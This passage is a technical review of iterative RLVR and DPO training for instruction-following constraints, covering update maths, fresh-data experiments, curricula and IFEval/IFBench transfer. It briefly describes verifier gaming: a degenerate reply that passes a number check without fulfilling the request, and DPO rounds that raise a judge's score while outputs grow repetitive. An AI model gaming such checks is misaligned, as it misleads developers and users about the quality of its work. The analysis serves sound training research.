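The arguments so far give a direction but no amounts. To see how far a round could move the pass rate, assume that the model finds the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective in every round, with the previous round's policy $\pi_k$ as the reference. The exact solution given earlier then becomes

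$$\pi_{k+1}(y) = \frac{1}{Z_k}\,\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z_k$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, rewrite the objective for any policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k) = \beta \log Z_k - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{k+1})$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{k+1}$, so no other policy does as well.

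With a reward of 1 or 0, the odds of passing therefore grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ in each round:

$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{k/\beta}$$

Starting from a pass rate of 0.05 with β at 1, five rounds give these results:

| Rounds completed | Pass rate | Mixed groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.28 | 93% |
| 3 | 0.51 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 91% |
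| 5 | 0.89 | 62% |

The pass rate changes most in the middle rounds, which also have the most mixed groups. If the reference had stayed fixed at the starting model, the ideal pass rate would have been 0.13 after every round.

A single round with β = 0.2 would also give 0.89, because five rounds with a reset reference have the same ideal result as one round with β divided by five.

GRPO behaves differently even with a fixed reference, because it divides rewards by their standard deviation. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, worked out the ideal pass rate for this case, leaving out the cap on each update. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the rule is

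$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})}}\right)$$

When passes are rare, the standard deviation is small and the update is large. With β at 1 and a starting pass rate of 0.05, the pass rate jumps to 0.84, drops to 0.44 and then 0.28, and settles at about 0.31. Mroueh proved that if the starting pass rate is between 0 and 1, exclusive, any pass rate the process settles at is higher than the starting one.

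The restraint disappears at the smaller β values developers often use. At β = 0.1, the exponent is at least 20, so the ideal pass rate is close to 1 for any prompt that the starting model answers correctly even 1% of the time. Mroueh used this value to train a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school math, and its success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%. That is a large gain but still far from 100%, so the formula describes what the objective rewards much better than it predicts the results of actual training.

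### Why resampling helps

Fresh answers help because real training uses a finite sample of answers. The formula that makes five rounds equivalent to one round with a smaller β assumes that the reward of every possible answer is known.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 answers from the starting model, of which 50 pass, and tries to reach a pass rate of 89% in one step by reweighting them. Each passing answer must count about 148 times as much as a failing one, so 5% of the sample carries 89% of the weight. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is then only about 64, meaning the 1,000 weighted answers provide about as much information as 64 unweighted ones.

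If the developer instead takes five steps with 1,000 fresh answers for each, a passing answer counts only 2.7 times as much as a failing one in each step, and the effective sample size never falls below about 780. Collecting all 5,000 answers from the starting model would give an effective sample of only about 320. The later samples also contain many more passing answers, and so more of the different ways to satisfy the constraint.

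Kim and colleagues have a theory of this effect for DPO. They measure how well a model's answers cover the differences that matter for the target policy, with a number $C$ that is larger when coverage is worse. Let $\epsilon$ be the error the developer will tolerate and $R$ a bound on the distance from the starting model to the target. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of samples needed is:

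- **Answers from the starting model only:** at least $C/\epsilon^2$.
- **Fresh answers in each round:** $R^2/\epsilon^2$ or $C \log(R/\epsilon)$, whichever is larger.

With $C$ at 1,000, $R$ at 7 and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, these come to 100,000 and about 5,000. Poor coverage multiplies the total amount of data that offline training needs. With fresh answers, training on the first batch gives the policy better coverage, so the next batch is more informative.

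The proof requires a first batch large enough to start this process. It also assumes a much simpler kind of policy than a real language model, and a reference that stays fixed while the answers are refreshed. Because the reference doesn't change between rounds, the benefit in the theory comes entirely from new answers and doesn't require a weaker KL penalty. In a summarisation experiment, Kim and colleagues also found that DPO with fresh answers kept improving, while DPO on the first round's answers soon stalled.

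Good coverage can also come from a designed set of samples. Kim and colleagues construct a fixed set that, when mixed half and half with the current policy's answers, reduces the error in two rounds. Building it requires a calculation over the possible answers to every prompt, which is feasible in a small mathematical model but hardly feasible for open-ended text. Sampling from the current model is a substitute that takes less computation and requires no advance knowledge of which answers will be informative.

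### What the rounds converge to

If the reference is reset, where does the process end? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, proved that ideal iterative DPO moves closer to an optimal policy $\pi^*$ in every round:

$$\text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{k+1}) \le \text{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_k) - \text{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$$

The last term is positive whenever the round changes the policy, so the distance to $\pi^*$ must fall. Li and colleagues call this a contraction, although the inequality gives no fixed rate of decrease.

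The meaning of the result depends on $\pi^*$, which the paper treats inconsistently. Li and colleagues define $\pi^*$ as the policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the preference oracle (whatever decides which of two answers is better). But their proof assumes that $\pi^*$ has the highest possible expected reward, which is generally false for that policy. With a verifier's rewards of 1 and 0, that policy would still give failing answers some probability, and repeated rounds of training would push their probability lower still. The theorem holds if $\pi^*$ is instead a policy that maximises the expected reward.

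Many policies give only answers that pass the verifier. The ideal rounds approach the one that keeps the starting model's passing answers in their original proportions and drops all the failures. The distance to that policy is $-\ln p_k$, where $p_k$ is the pass rate after round $k$. In the five-round example, it falls from 3.00 to 2.08, 1.27, 0.67, 0.30 and 0.12. With a verifier, each ideal round divides the odds of failing by $e^{1/\beta}$.

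The same inequality holds for a policy that always replies "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", as long as the starting model gives that reply some probability. In each round, the distance to this useless policy falls by exactly as much as the distance to a policy that writes good explanations with five numbers. The theorem guarantees progress towards passing the check, but it doesn't guarantee progress towards fulfilling the request or establish what happens to false positives in practice.

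Li and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the better answer wins a comparison with a probability that depends on the difference in reward. A difference of 1 gives it a 73% chance of winning. A verifier always ranks a passing answer above a failing one, which corresponds to an infinite difference. The DPO loss on such pairs keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further, so it has no finite optimum. How far a round of DPO moves the model therefore depends on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β, and the table of pass rates describes the KL-penalised objective better than it describes any particular DPO run.

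Kim and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same mathematics and advise keeping the starting model as the reference. They want the policy that balances reward against distance from the starting model, and repeatedly resetting the reference overshoots it. In the limit, all the probability goes to the answer with the highest reward. With a verifier the collapse is less extreme, because many different answers share the top reward and the ideal update preserves the variety among them. The advice still makes sense if the developer wants the KL penalty to limit the whole run.

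Their experiment is weaker than their argument. They ran five rounds of REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward and resets the reference each round. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, rose from 40.8% after the first round to 43.8% after the third, then fell to 42.9%. A version corrected for the compounding kept improving and reached 44.1%. But REBEL's penalty strength was $10^{-6}$ in the first round, $10^{-4}$ in the second and $10^{-2}$ after that. According to the formula, the first round supplied about 99% of the total push towards reward and the last two added almost nothing, so compounding can't easily explain a decline that began in the fourth round. A change of about one point may also be partly noise.

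### When almost every answer fails

Fresh answers expose a weakness only if the model sometimes gets the prompt right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when $p$ is very small, the chance of a mixed group is roughly $Kp$. With eight answers and a pass rate of 0.001, fewer than one group in a hundred is mixed. The ideal update would raise this prompt's pass rate above 0.5 in seven rounds at β = 1, but a real model would usually get no signal from the prompt in the first round.

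Even the ideal update cannot raise a pass rate of exactly zero, because it only multiplies the current rate by some factor. This roughly matches Mroueh's experiment, where the success rate on problems that the starting model never solved hardly changed during training.

Huang and colleagues found a sharp boundary between multiplication problems that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned through training and ones it did not. The model learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When they trained the same model only on five-digit numbers, its accuracy was still zero after 1,000 steps. Mixing in easier problems can help a model cross such a boundary, but only if the gaps in difficulty are small. When the gaps were large, as in a mixture of three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the longest numbers stayed at zero throughout training.

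For constraints, this suggests including "exactly two numbers" and "exactly three numbers" if the model can't yet manage five, although multiplication is only a loose analogy. Answers from another model also have a clear advantage over fresh ones when the model can't yet succeed on its own. In their simplified setting, Huang and colleagues proved that supervised training on correct solutions succeeds on problems too long for reinforcement learning to start on, because it shows the model the right next step at every point. AutoIF's initial fine-tuning on a stronger model's accepted answers can likewise help the target model produce a few successes of its own before the first round.

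## How much does fresh data help, and for how many rounds?

Four studies have compared training on older answers with training on fresher ones. Dong and colleagues compared offline with online DPO in AutoIF, and Lanchantin and colleagues varied the synchronisation interval on math problems and general chat. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tülu 3 model either with DPO on existing answers or with GRPO on new ones. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a recipe for RLVR on constraints, compared one large round of DPO with eight smaller ones.

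All the trained models in the table have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training on fresher answers worked better every time, but the advantage ranged from half a point to 30 points.

| Experiment | Source of the older answers | Test | Older answers | Fresher answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIF, supervised by Qwen2-72B | Qwen2-72B | IFEval | 56.2 | 57.9 |
| AutoIF, supervised by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | IFEval | 68.9 | 69.4 |
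| Math | The starting model | Math500 | 53.7 | 57.2 to 58.9 |
| General chat | The starting model | AlpacaEval | 53.2 | 75.2 to 83.1 |
| Tülu 3, DPO against GRPO | Five other models | IFEval | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| IFDecorator, one round of DPO against eight | The starting model | IFEval | 71.5 | 72.6 |

The scores are comparable only within a row. For example, AutoIF reports loose, constraint-level accuracy on IFEval, while IFDecorator reports strict, prompt-level accuracy.

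### Changing only the age of the answers

Lanchantin and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of fresh data, because most of their runs share the same loss, prompts and starting model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On Math500, the model scored 47.4 before training and 53.7 after offline DPO. It scored 58.9 with new answers every 100 steps, 57.2 with them every 10 steps, 58.7 with them at every step, and 58.1 with GRPO. The standard errors are between one and two points, so these four results are effectively tied. A larger, less noisy test showed the same pattern, with offline DPO at 36.4 and all the runs with fresher data between 38.8 and 39.6.

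A developer could therefore refresh the answers every 100 steps without any measurable loss. This saves time because the generating copy of the model can write all the answers for the next 100 steps in parallel while training continues.

The gap is much larger for general chat. The starting model won 27.3% of its AlpacaEval comparisons, offline DPO raised this to 53.2%, and DPO with new answers at every step raised it to 83.1%. Generating new answers every 5 steps gave 78.7%, and every 10 steps gave 81.6%. Training was too unstable with an interval of 100 steps, perhaps because these runs had only 1,000 prompts. One pass through the prompts took 32 steps, so the model trained on answers from the same old model for about three passes before getting new ones. The full 1,500 steps made about 47 passes, and offline DPO used the starting model's answers for all of them. With more prompts and fewer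 passes, offline training might not have fallen so far behind.

The chat result also has limited relevance to constraints, because the reward came from a learned reward model, not a verifier. A reward model scores answers on a continuous scale, so almost every prompt has a best and a worst answer to pair, which is not true with a pass-or-fail check. The reward model also gave long answers higher scores, and answers grew longer during training. Lanchantin and colleagues accounted for this when choosing which checkpoint to keep, and the AlpacaEval scores are also corrected for length.

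They also found that, in the math runs, fast training was more likely to lead to very short answers and falling rewards when the reference model stayed fixed. Updating the reference along with the generating copy reduced this risk. Kim and colleagues instead recommend a fixed reference, for the theoretical reasons in the previous section. Both could be right, since a fixed reference limits the total drift and a moving one may keep each update stable, so a developer can't settle the choice from theory alone.

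### What the constraint experiments add

AutoIF used real constraint checks, and its gains from fresh data were small. With Qwen2-72B as the supervising model, online DPO beat offline DPO by 1.7 points on IFEval and 2.6 on FollowBench. With GPT-4, the differences were 0.5 and 1.3. Under loose prompt-level scoring, online DPO passed about ten more of IFEval's 541 prompts with Qwen2-72B supervision and about one more with GPT-4. Llama 3 8B also scored higher with online DPO, at 56.0 versus 54.1, so the effect is probably real, but Dong and colleagues give no error bars and its size is uncertain.

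Dong and colleagues conclude that on-policy training "can effectively target and enhance the model's weaknesses". Their comparison can't establish this, because the online answers were fresher and also came from a different model. The trained model wrote them, while the supervising model wrote the offline answers.

Online DPO may have added less with GPT-4 because offline DPO had left less for fresh answers to correct. Offline DPO on GPT-4's data had already raised the fine-tuned model's IFEval score by 6.3 points, compared with 0.8 on Qwen2-72B's data. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 supplied nearly four times as many pairs. On FollowBench, however, good answers from the stronger model did not fully replace the model's own. Offline DPO on GPT-4's data lowered the score from 55.1 to 54.4, and online DPO raised it to 55.7.

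Pyatkin and colleagues report a far larger difference. They compared DPO and GRPO using the same 31,751 prompts and the same verification functions. When they started from a Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO, further DPO gave 79.67 on IFEval and GRPO gave 89.65. When they started from an earlier checkpoint that had only been fine-tuned, DPO gave 76.89 and GRPO gave 85.77.

GRPO and DPO differ here in at least three ways. GRPO has a different loss, it trains on new answers, and those answers come from the model itself, whereas the DPO pairs came from five other models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The more advanced checkpoint scored 81.1 before either kind of training. If Pyatkin and colleagues scored it in the same way, DPO on other models' answers made it slightly worse. The 10-point gap between the methods may therefore be due as much to unsuitable pairs as to the value of fresh answers.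 The gap also nearly disappears on IFBench, whose constraints were absent from training. GRPO scored 30.6 there and DPO scored 29.3, a difference of about four prompts in 300.

### Eight rounds that gained nothing

The IFDecorator result is the hardest to fit with the others. Guo and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 393 of IFEval's 541 prompts correctly. They then tried three alternatives to GRPO, each with 64 answers per prompt:

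| Method | IFEval | Prompts answered correctly | Training prompts that gave a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 72.64 | 393 | – |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one round | 72.09 | 390 | 40.33% |
| DPO, one round | 71.53 | 387 | 20.22% |
| DPO, eight rounds of eight answers | 72.64 | 393 | 17.63% |
| Full recipe with GRPO | 83.73 | 453 | – |

Guo and colleagues blame the small share of usable prompts. They had chosen prompts that were difficult for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a much larger model, and many were apparently too difficult for the 7B model to answer correctly even once.

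This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO needs mixed groups too. It sampled only five answers per prompt at a time, which makes a mixed group less likely than with eight. Guo and colleagues selected the checkpoint after 600 steps with a batch size of 64. If that means 64 prompts, GRPO had generated about 53 answers per prompt by then, fewer than the 64 that DPO had. Its score still rose by 60 test prompts, while DPO's did not rise at all.

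In the table, about 40% of the prompts had at least one passing answer, but only 20% also had a failure that DPO could use. Guo and colleagues took their DPO settings from AutoIF, where a rejected answer has to fail every check. If they kept that rule, many groups contained partial failures that DPO ignored and GRPO could use, so GRPO would have had up to twice as many useful prompts. Without the rule, the percentages would mean that all 64 answers passed for a fifth of the prompts, which would be odd for prompts that a stronger model usually failed.

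GRPO also refreshed its answers 600 times, while DPO did so only eight times. A prompt that the model could never answer at the start might become answerable after 50 steps, and GRPO could begin learning from it almost immediately. The full recipe has other advantages, including a reward that also checks the user's intent.

A change of exactly zero after eight rounds may also mean that training barely changed the model. Having few pairs doesn't necessarily cause this. Dong and colleagues found that 1/64 of their GPT-4 pairs, or roughly 230, brought Qwen2-7B to nearly 55% on IFEval (loose prompt-level scoring), compared with 52.9% after fine-tuning alone. The IFDecorator runs should have had more than 600 usable prompts. Guo and colleagues don't report trying other DPO settings, so their result is weak evidence that iterative DPO fails on constraints in general.

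### What could explain the differences

The share of usable prompts explains some of the variation. In general chat, almost every prompt could form a pair, and fresh answers improved DPO by 25 to 30 points. In math, about half could, and the improvement was 3.5 to 5 points. In IFDecorator, less than a fifth could, and the improvement was about one point. The tests and their scales differ, so the pattern is only suggestive, but the theory of mixed groups would predict it.

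The starting model matters too. AutoIF trained a base model that initially met about half of IFEval's constraints, and almost any reasonable data could improve it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by contrast, had already been trained extensively as an assistant.

Another possible cause is the pairs themselves. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SPAR* that two independently sampled answers differ in many ways unrelated to the constraint. If the user asks for a story that ends with a certain sentence, the accepted answer might be *Little Red Riding Hood* and the rejected one *Hansel and Gretel*. DPO then teaches the model to prefer *Little Red Riding Hood* as well as the right ending.

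They tested this with two artificial tasks. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, such as 12 a's. The rejected answers were in lowercase. When the accepted answers were in capitals, the model quickly learned to write capitals but learned to count less well than when both were in lowercase. In the other task, the model had to begin and end a story with given sentences. Training on pairs of accepted and rejected answers with different stories made it less accurate, while training on pairs that kept the same story made it more accurate.

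This problem should be worse when different models write the two answers, as they often did in Pyatkin and colleagues' pairs. DPO could then train the model to imitate the style of whichever model passes more often. GRPO compares several answers from the same model, so irrelevant differences are more likely to cancel out. Still, Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO performed about as well as GRPO on math, which suggests that the DPO loss isn't a serious handicap when the pairs are fresh and plentiful.

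A much more direct test would use IFEval-style checks and vary the synchronisation interval while keeping the loss and prompts fixed. None of the four did this. For constraints, the best available estimate is that fresh data alone adds a few points. The larger figures include the effects of other changes.

### How the gains change from round to round

Cheng and colleagues report scores after every round. Their method, SPaR, starts with two copies of the same model: an actor that answers prompts, and a refiner that judges the answers and revises the ones that fail. The actor then trains with DPO on pairs of a failed answer and its revision, while the refiner trains on its successful revisions and on the verdicts that most of its votes supported. A language model rather than a program therefore judges the answers during training, although IFEval's programs compute the test scores.

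*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar loop on logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the model must work out who is who. Gemma 3 4B generated the answers, judged them by repeated voting and trained on the resulting DPO pairs. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

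| Rounds completed | SPaR on IFEval | SPaR on FollowBench | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.0 | 66.8 | 31.0 |
| 1 | 80.3 | 67.5 | 40.7 |
| 2 | 81.1 | 68.2 | 43.3 |
| 3 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 44.1 |

The SPaR scores are for Llama 3 8B Instruct after an initial stage of fine-tuning, and the IFEval column averages the four scoring variants. The first round added 2.3 points on IFEval, and the next two added 0.8 and 0.7. The three gains on FollowBench were nearly equal.

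SPaR used 10,000 new prompts in every round, so these gains don't come from fresh answers alone. Without iterative training, the final score was 0.9 points lower on strict prompt-level IFEval, or about five prompts, and 2.0 points lower on FollowBench. The whole process after fine-tuning added 4.6 points on the same IFEval measure, so most of that improvement would have come without splitting training into rounds. The drop from removing the rounds is close to the difference between online and offline DPO in AutoIF, though the two methods have little else in common.

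The third round helped less on the logic puzzles than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for how strongly the votes had to agree for the model's verdict to count, and 44.1 is the best of the four results. The other three were 42.5, 40.4 and 42.6, all below the model's score of 43.3 before the round. Averaged over the four thresholds, the third round lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

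But the model could still learn a good deal from the training prompts. When Qi and colleagues used the answer key to label the pairs in the third round, the score rose from 43.3 to 52.6. Doing the same in the second round raised it from 40.7 to 53.2. The model's own verdicts were no longer accurate enough to produce such gains. A program that counts words can label pairs more accurately, although a wrong or incomplete check could limit training in a similar way.

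Measuring progress with the same model that judges the answers can hide such a limit. Cheng and colleagues tested how often SPaR's refiner successfully repaired a failed answer. The success rate rose from 74.5% after the second round to 79.0% after the third when GPT-4o judged the repairs, but from 76.0% to 90.5% when the third-round refiner judged them.

### Two analogies from other tasks

Diminishing returns also appear with a verifier that is almost impossible to fool. In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In each round, the model searched for proofs and then trained on those that Lean accepted. Two rounds raised the share of test problems it solved in one attempt from 13.25% to 28.75%, and the share within 32 attempts from 32% to 50%. The largest gain came in the first round.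 Li, Nie and colleagues suggest that the model learns to solve the easy and moderate problems in early rounds, which leaves the hard ones for later.

Proof search is only an analogy for instruction following, because a proof takes many dependent steps while a constraint such as "no commas" needs little reasoning. This training was also supervised rather than based on DPO pairs. The result still shows that a slowdown needn't come from verifier errors. DPO on a different signal then raised the 32-attempt score from 50% to 55.25%. It penalized steps in the model's searches that were valid in Lean but didn't lead to a proof, and gave less weight to tokens to which the model assigned very low probability.

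More rounds can also make the text worse while the score keeps rising. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. Training ran for up to six rounds of DPO, each with eight new reconstructions per input and a new reference model. The main score measures how well another model can answer questions about the original text from the reconstruction. In this table, an output is "repetitive" if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

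| Model that wrote the activations and the text | Measure | Before DPO | After 1 round | After 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Score | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |
| | Repetitive outputs | 0.6% | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | Score | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| | Repetitive outputs | 0.3% | 30.1% | 55.5% |

The gains shrank here too, from about 0.05 in the first round to between 0.02 and 0.03 in each of the next three. The checkpoint that Zhao and colleagues selected on validation data usually came from the fourth or fifth round. By then more than half of the Mistral outputs were highly repetitive. The same judging model supplied both the training reward and the final score, and it could still find the right facts in a repetitive text.

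This reward is quite different from a constraint check, but the lesson probably carries over. A developer who decides when to stop training using only the training reward, or a test that closely resembles it, may keep going long after users would prefer an earlier model.

### Why the gains stop

With a fixed set of prompts, training gradually runs out of signal, because prompts the model can learn become all-pass, prompts beyond its reach stay all-fail, and neither kind forms a mixed group. For example, a set of 1,000 prompts might include 500 with a pass rate of 0.5, 200 with a pass rate of 0.05, and 300 that are impossible for the model. Under the ideal update from the previous section, with β at 1 and a new reference each round, about 560 groups of eight would be mixed at the start. That number would rise to 590 after one round, then fall to 360 after three and 150 after five. By then,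 the model would be nearly perfect on most of the prompts it could learn and no better on the 300 impossible ones.

Real models also lose variety. Lanchantin and colleagues measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell sharply in all their math runs with fresher answers. They saw no fall in the offline run, but they couldn't have, because they measured it there on answers from the unchanged starting model. A model with low entropy tends to write eight similar answers, which are likely to pass or fail together. Adding a reward for entropy did not reliably solve the problem.

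Qi and colleagues also found that training on self-judged pairs made a single answer more likely to be right but hardly changed the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right. Training mostly increased how often the model gave solutions it could already find.

### Making the prompts harder

If the old prompts no longer produce failures, a developer can write harder ones, most obviously by adding constraints. But the number of constraints is a poor guide to difficulty. In Guo and colleagues' data, some prompts with few constraints were hard and some with many were easy. Others were impossible because their constraints contradicted each other.

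Their data generator therefore measures difficulty directly. It starts with about 21,000 prompts from public datasets and works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct writes eight answers to a prompt, and the verifier checks them.
2. If between one and four answers pass, the generator keeps the prompt.
3. If more than four pass, a language model adds constraints and updates the checks.
4. If none pass, the generator builds a new version from the original prompt.
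5. The new versions go through the same test, for up to five iterations.

Later iterations add more constraints at a time, including some from IFEval's list. A language model also checks that the new version keeps all of the original task. After five iterations, 7,324 prompts were in the target range and 10,772 still had no passing answer. Guo and colleagues discarded the second group, then removed math, coding and logic tasks, which their verifier couldn't judge properly. This left 3,625 prompts for training and 200 for validation.

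Leaving out the difficulty filter reduced the 7B model's IFEval score from 83.73 to 79.11, a loss of 4.62 points out of a total gain of 11.09. Removing the filter for math, coding and logic lowered the score by a similar amount, 4.43 points, and the average on 12 general benchmarks by 4.78. Removing the difficulty filter hardly changed that average. This makes sense because an impossible prompt wastes computing time but gives no misleading signal, while a faulty check on a math problem can reward the wrong answer.

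The experiment doesn't show whether the unfiltered model would have caught up with longer training. If more than half of its prompts were impossible, it received less than half as much useful signal per step as the filtered model. A developer with spare computing time might therefore lose less than 4.62 points by skipping the filter.

The generator also sets the difficulty only once, for a 32B model that may not be the one in training. The 7B model began with prompts that were too hard for it and learned to follow some of them, which may have helped GRPO in later steps. A stronger model would instead find the prompts too easy. Qwen3-8B, which already scored 83.18 on IFEval before training, gained only 2.22 points from the same recipe. Running the generator again between rounds, with the current model writing the test answers, would keep the prompts at a suitable difficulty, but the original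 run took about 25 hours on eight GPUs.

Moving to harder prompts doesn't always beat another round on the old ones. Qi and colleagues trained on puzzles with two or three people and then moved to puzzles with four or five. With self-judged pairs, the best second round on the harder puzzles scored 44.8, compared with 43.3 for the best second round on the old ones. With the answer key, the scores were almost identical, at 53.3 and 53.2. The model still got many of the easier puzzles wrong, so they still produced useful failures to train on.

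### Learning from groups that all fail

Another remedy is to turn failed answers into training data, which SPaR does by revising them. When the refiner rejects an answer, it writes several revisions and judges each one. If none passes, it keeps revising them until one does. The original answer and the successful revision form a DPO pair, even if every answer the actor wrote had failed. Because the refiner changes as little as possible, the pair also has fewer irrelevant differences.

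Removing the search through successive revisions lowered strict prompt-level IFEval by 2.0 points, more than removing the iterative training did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the model lost its most difficult examples, which needed several attempts to repair.

Revision requires a model that can use criticism. Qi and colleagues added feedback and revision to their first round on the logic puzzles, with mixed results:

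| Model | Before training | Best result without revision | With revision | With the answer key, no revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 |

The 12B model almost matched training with the answer key, while the 1B model gained nothing. Small models often turned correct solutions into wrong ones when revising.

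SDPO (2026), a form of self-distillation from feedback, doesn't need a successful revision. After a failed answer, it adds the feedback to the model's prompt and recomputes the probability of each token in that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards the recomputed ones. The same model is both teacher and student, and the only difference is that the teacher's prompt includes the feedback.

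Constraint checks suit this method well, because a program that counts numbers can also report the count. Suppose all eight explanations of photosynthesis contain seven numbers instead of the required five. GRPO would get no training signal from them, because they all receive the same reward. With the message "found seven numbers, expected five", the model could lower the probability of the extra numbers and leave the rest of the explanation alone. How much it learns depends on whether it can tell from the message which words to change. Gemma 3 1B did not benefit from revision, which suggests that a small model may not be able to do this.

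## Does the skill carry over to constraints the model was not trained on?

Many of the gains described so far are on IFEval, which has only 25 types of constraint. Tülu 3 and several later recipes trained on those same types, attached to other requests. A model could therefore overfit, raising its IFEval score by learning 25 separate tricks, such as avoiding commas or counting bullet points, without getting better at following constraints it has never seen.

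### How IFBench tests for overfitting

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench to measure performance on unfamiliar constraints. They collected constraints that language-model users outside their team had tried, and wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying. They kept the 58 types that a Python function could easily check. One requires every Nth word to be in French, another allows only words whose length is a prime number, and a third requires two statements for every question.

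Most of the requests come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Pyatkin and colleagues used conversations that the public release had left out, so that models were unlikely to have trained on them. People checked that each constraint made sense with its request. A small group of "custom" prompts has no separate request. One of these tells the model to count from 10 to 50 but print only multiples of 7.

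According to *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026), 256 of IFBench's 300 prompts have one constraint and 44 have two. In IFEval, 236 of the 541 prompts have two or three. IFBench's difficulty therefore doesn't come from the number of constraints per prompt.

In 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only 2 billion parameters. On IFBench, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50%. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints.

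The gap alone is weak evidence for that, because many of IFBench's constraints are also harder. For example, alternating between words with odd and even numbers of syllables would be difficult even for a model that had never seen IFEval. Training a model on some constraints and measuring how much each score changes is more informative.

### What training does to both scores

Pyatkin and colleagues call their GRPO recipe IF-RLVR and the 29 training constraints they wrote for it IFTrain. They applied the recipe to Tülu 3 8B as it stood after DPO:

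| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO, the starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| Finished Tülu 3 8B | 82.4 | 28.9 |
| Starting point plus IF-RLVR | 92.2 | 44.6 |

The paper gives Tülu 3's IFBench score after this training as 45.9 in the introduction and 44.6 in the results. The second figure is probably right, because the results list 45.9 as the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The paper compares Tülu 3's new score with the 28.9 scored by the finished Tülu 3, but the training started from a different version of the model. Measured from that version, the gain is 19 points, or about 57 more prompts followed correctly.

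The skill clearly carries over to some extent, but a high IFEval score doesn't guarantee it. In the comparison of DPO and GRPO described earlier, GRPO started from the same checkpoint and reached 89.65 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench. The final recipe scored 14 points higher on IFBench, though less than 3 points higher on IFEval. The difference may come from the training prompts. For the comparison with DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues could use only prompts on which at least one of five existing models had met every constraint, and those were mostly easy.

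Their other experiments also suggest that variety and difficulty help:

- **More constraints per prompt.** They trained on prompts with up to one, two and so on up to six constraints. Training with up to five or six worked better than stopping at three, even though IFEval never has more than three constraints in a prompt and IFBench never more than two.
- **More types of constraint.** They trained on all of IFTrain plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 of IFEval's types. The full set gave the best IFEval score, while the number of IFEval types made less difference to IFBench.
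- **Wider ranges of values.** Many constraints contain a number, such as the N in "at most N sentences". Training on values that never occur in the test gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. A wider range that included the test's values did as well as the test's range, and often better.

The result on ranges may be weaker evidence about transfer than it seems. In the paper's example, the training values of N run from 20 to 40 and the test values from 1 to 20. Most ordinary answers have fewer than 20 sentences, so nearly every answer in a training group would pass and the model would learn very little from GRPO. It may have done worse for that reason, rather than because it failed to apply what it had learned to smaller numbers.

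Their test of leaving out whole categories has a similar problem. Removing length or keyword constraints from training hurt the IFEval score most, while removing capitalization or format constraints hardly changed it. But the starting model already met 94.2% of the format constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints, so it had almost nothing left to learn about format. The small effect of removing format constraints is therefore weak evidence that skill with formats transfers from other constraints.

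### Reasoning first

Pyatkin and colleagues also trained base models, using a special prompt format that told them to reason before answering.

| Model family | Base model with reasoning: IFEval | Base model with reasoning: IFBench | Assistant model: IFEval | Assistant model: IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (assistant: Tülu 3 after DPO) | 88.2 | 54.1 | 92.2 | 44.6 |
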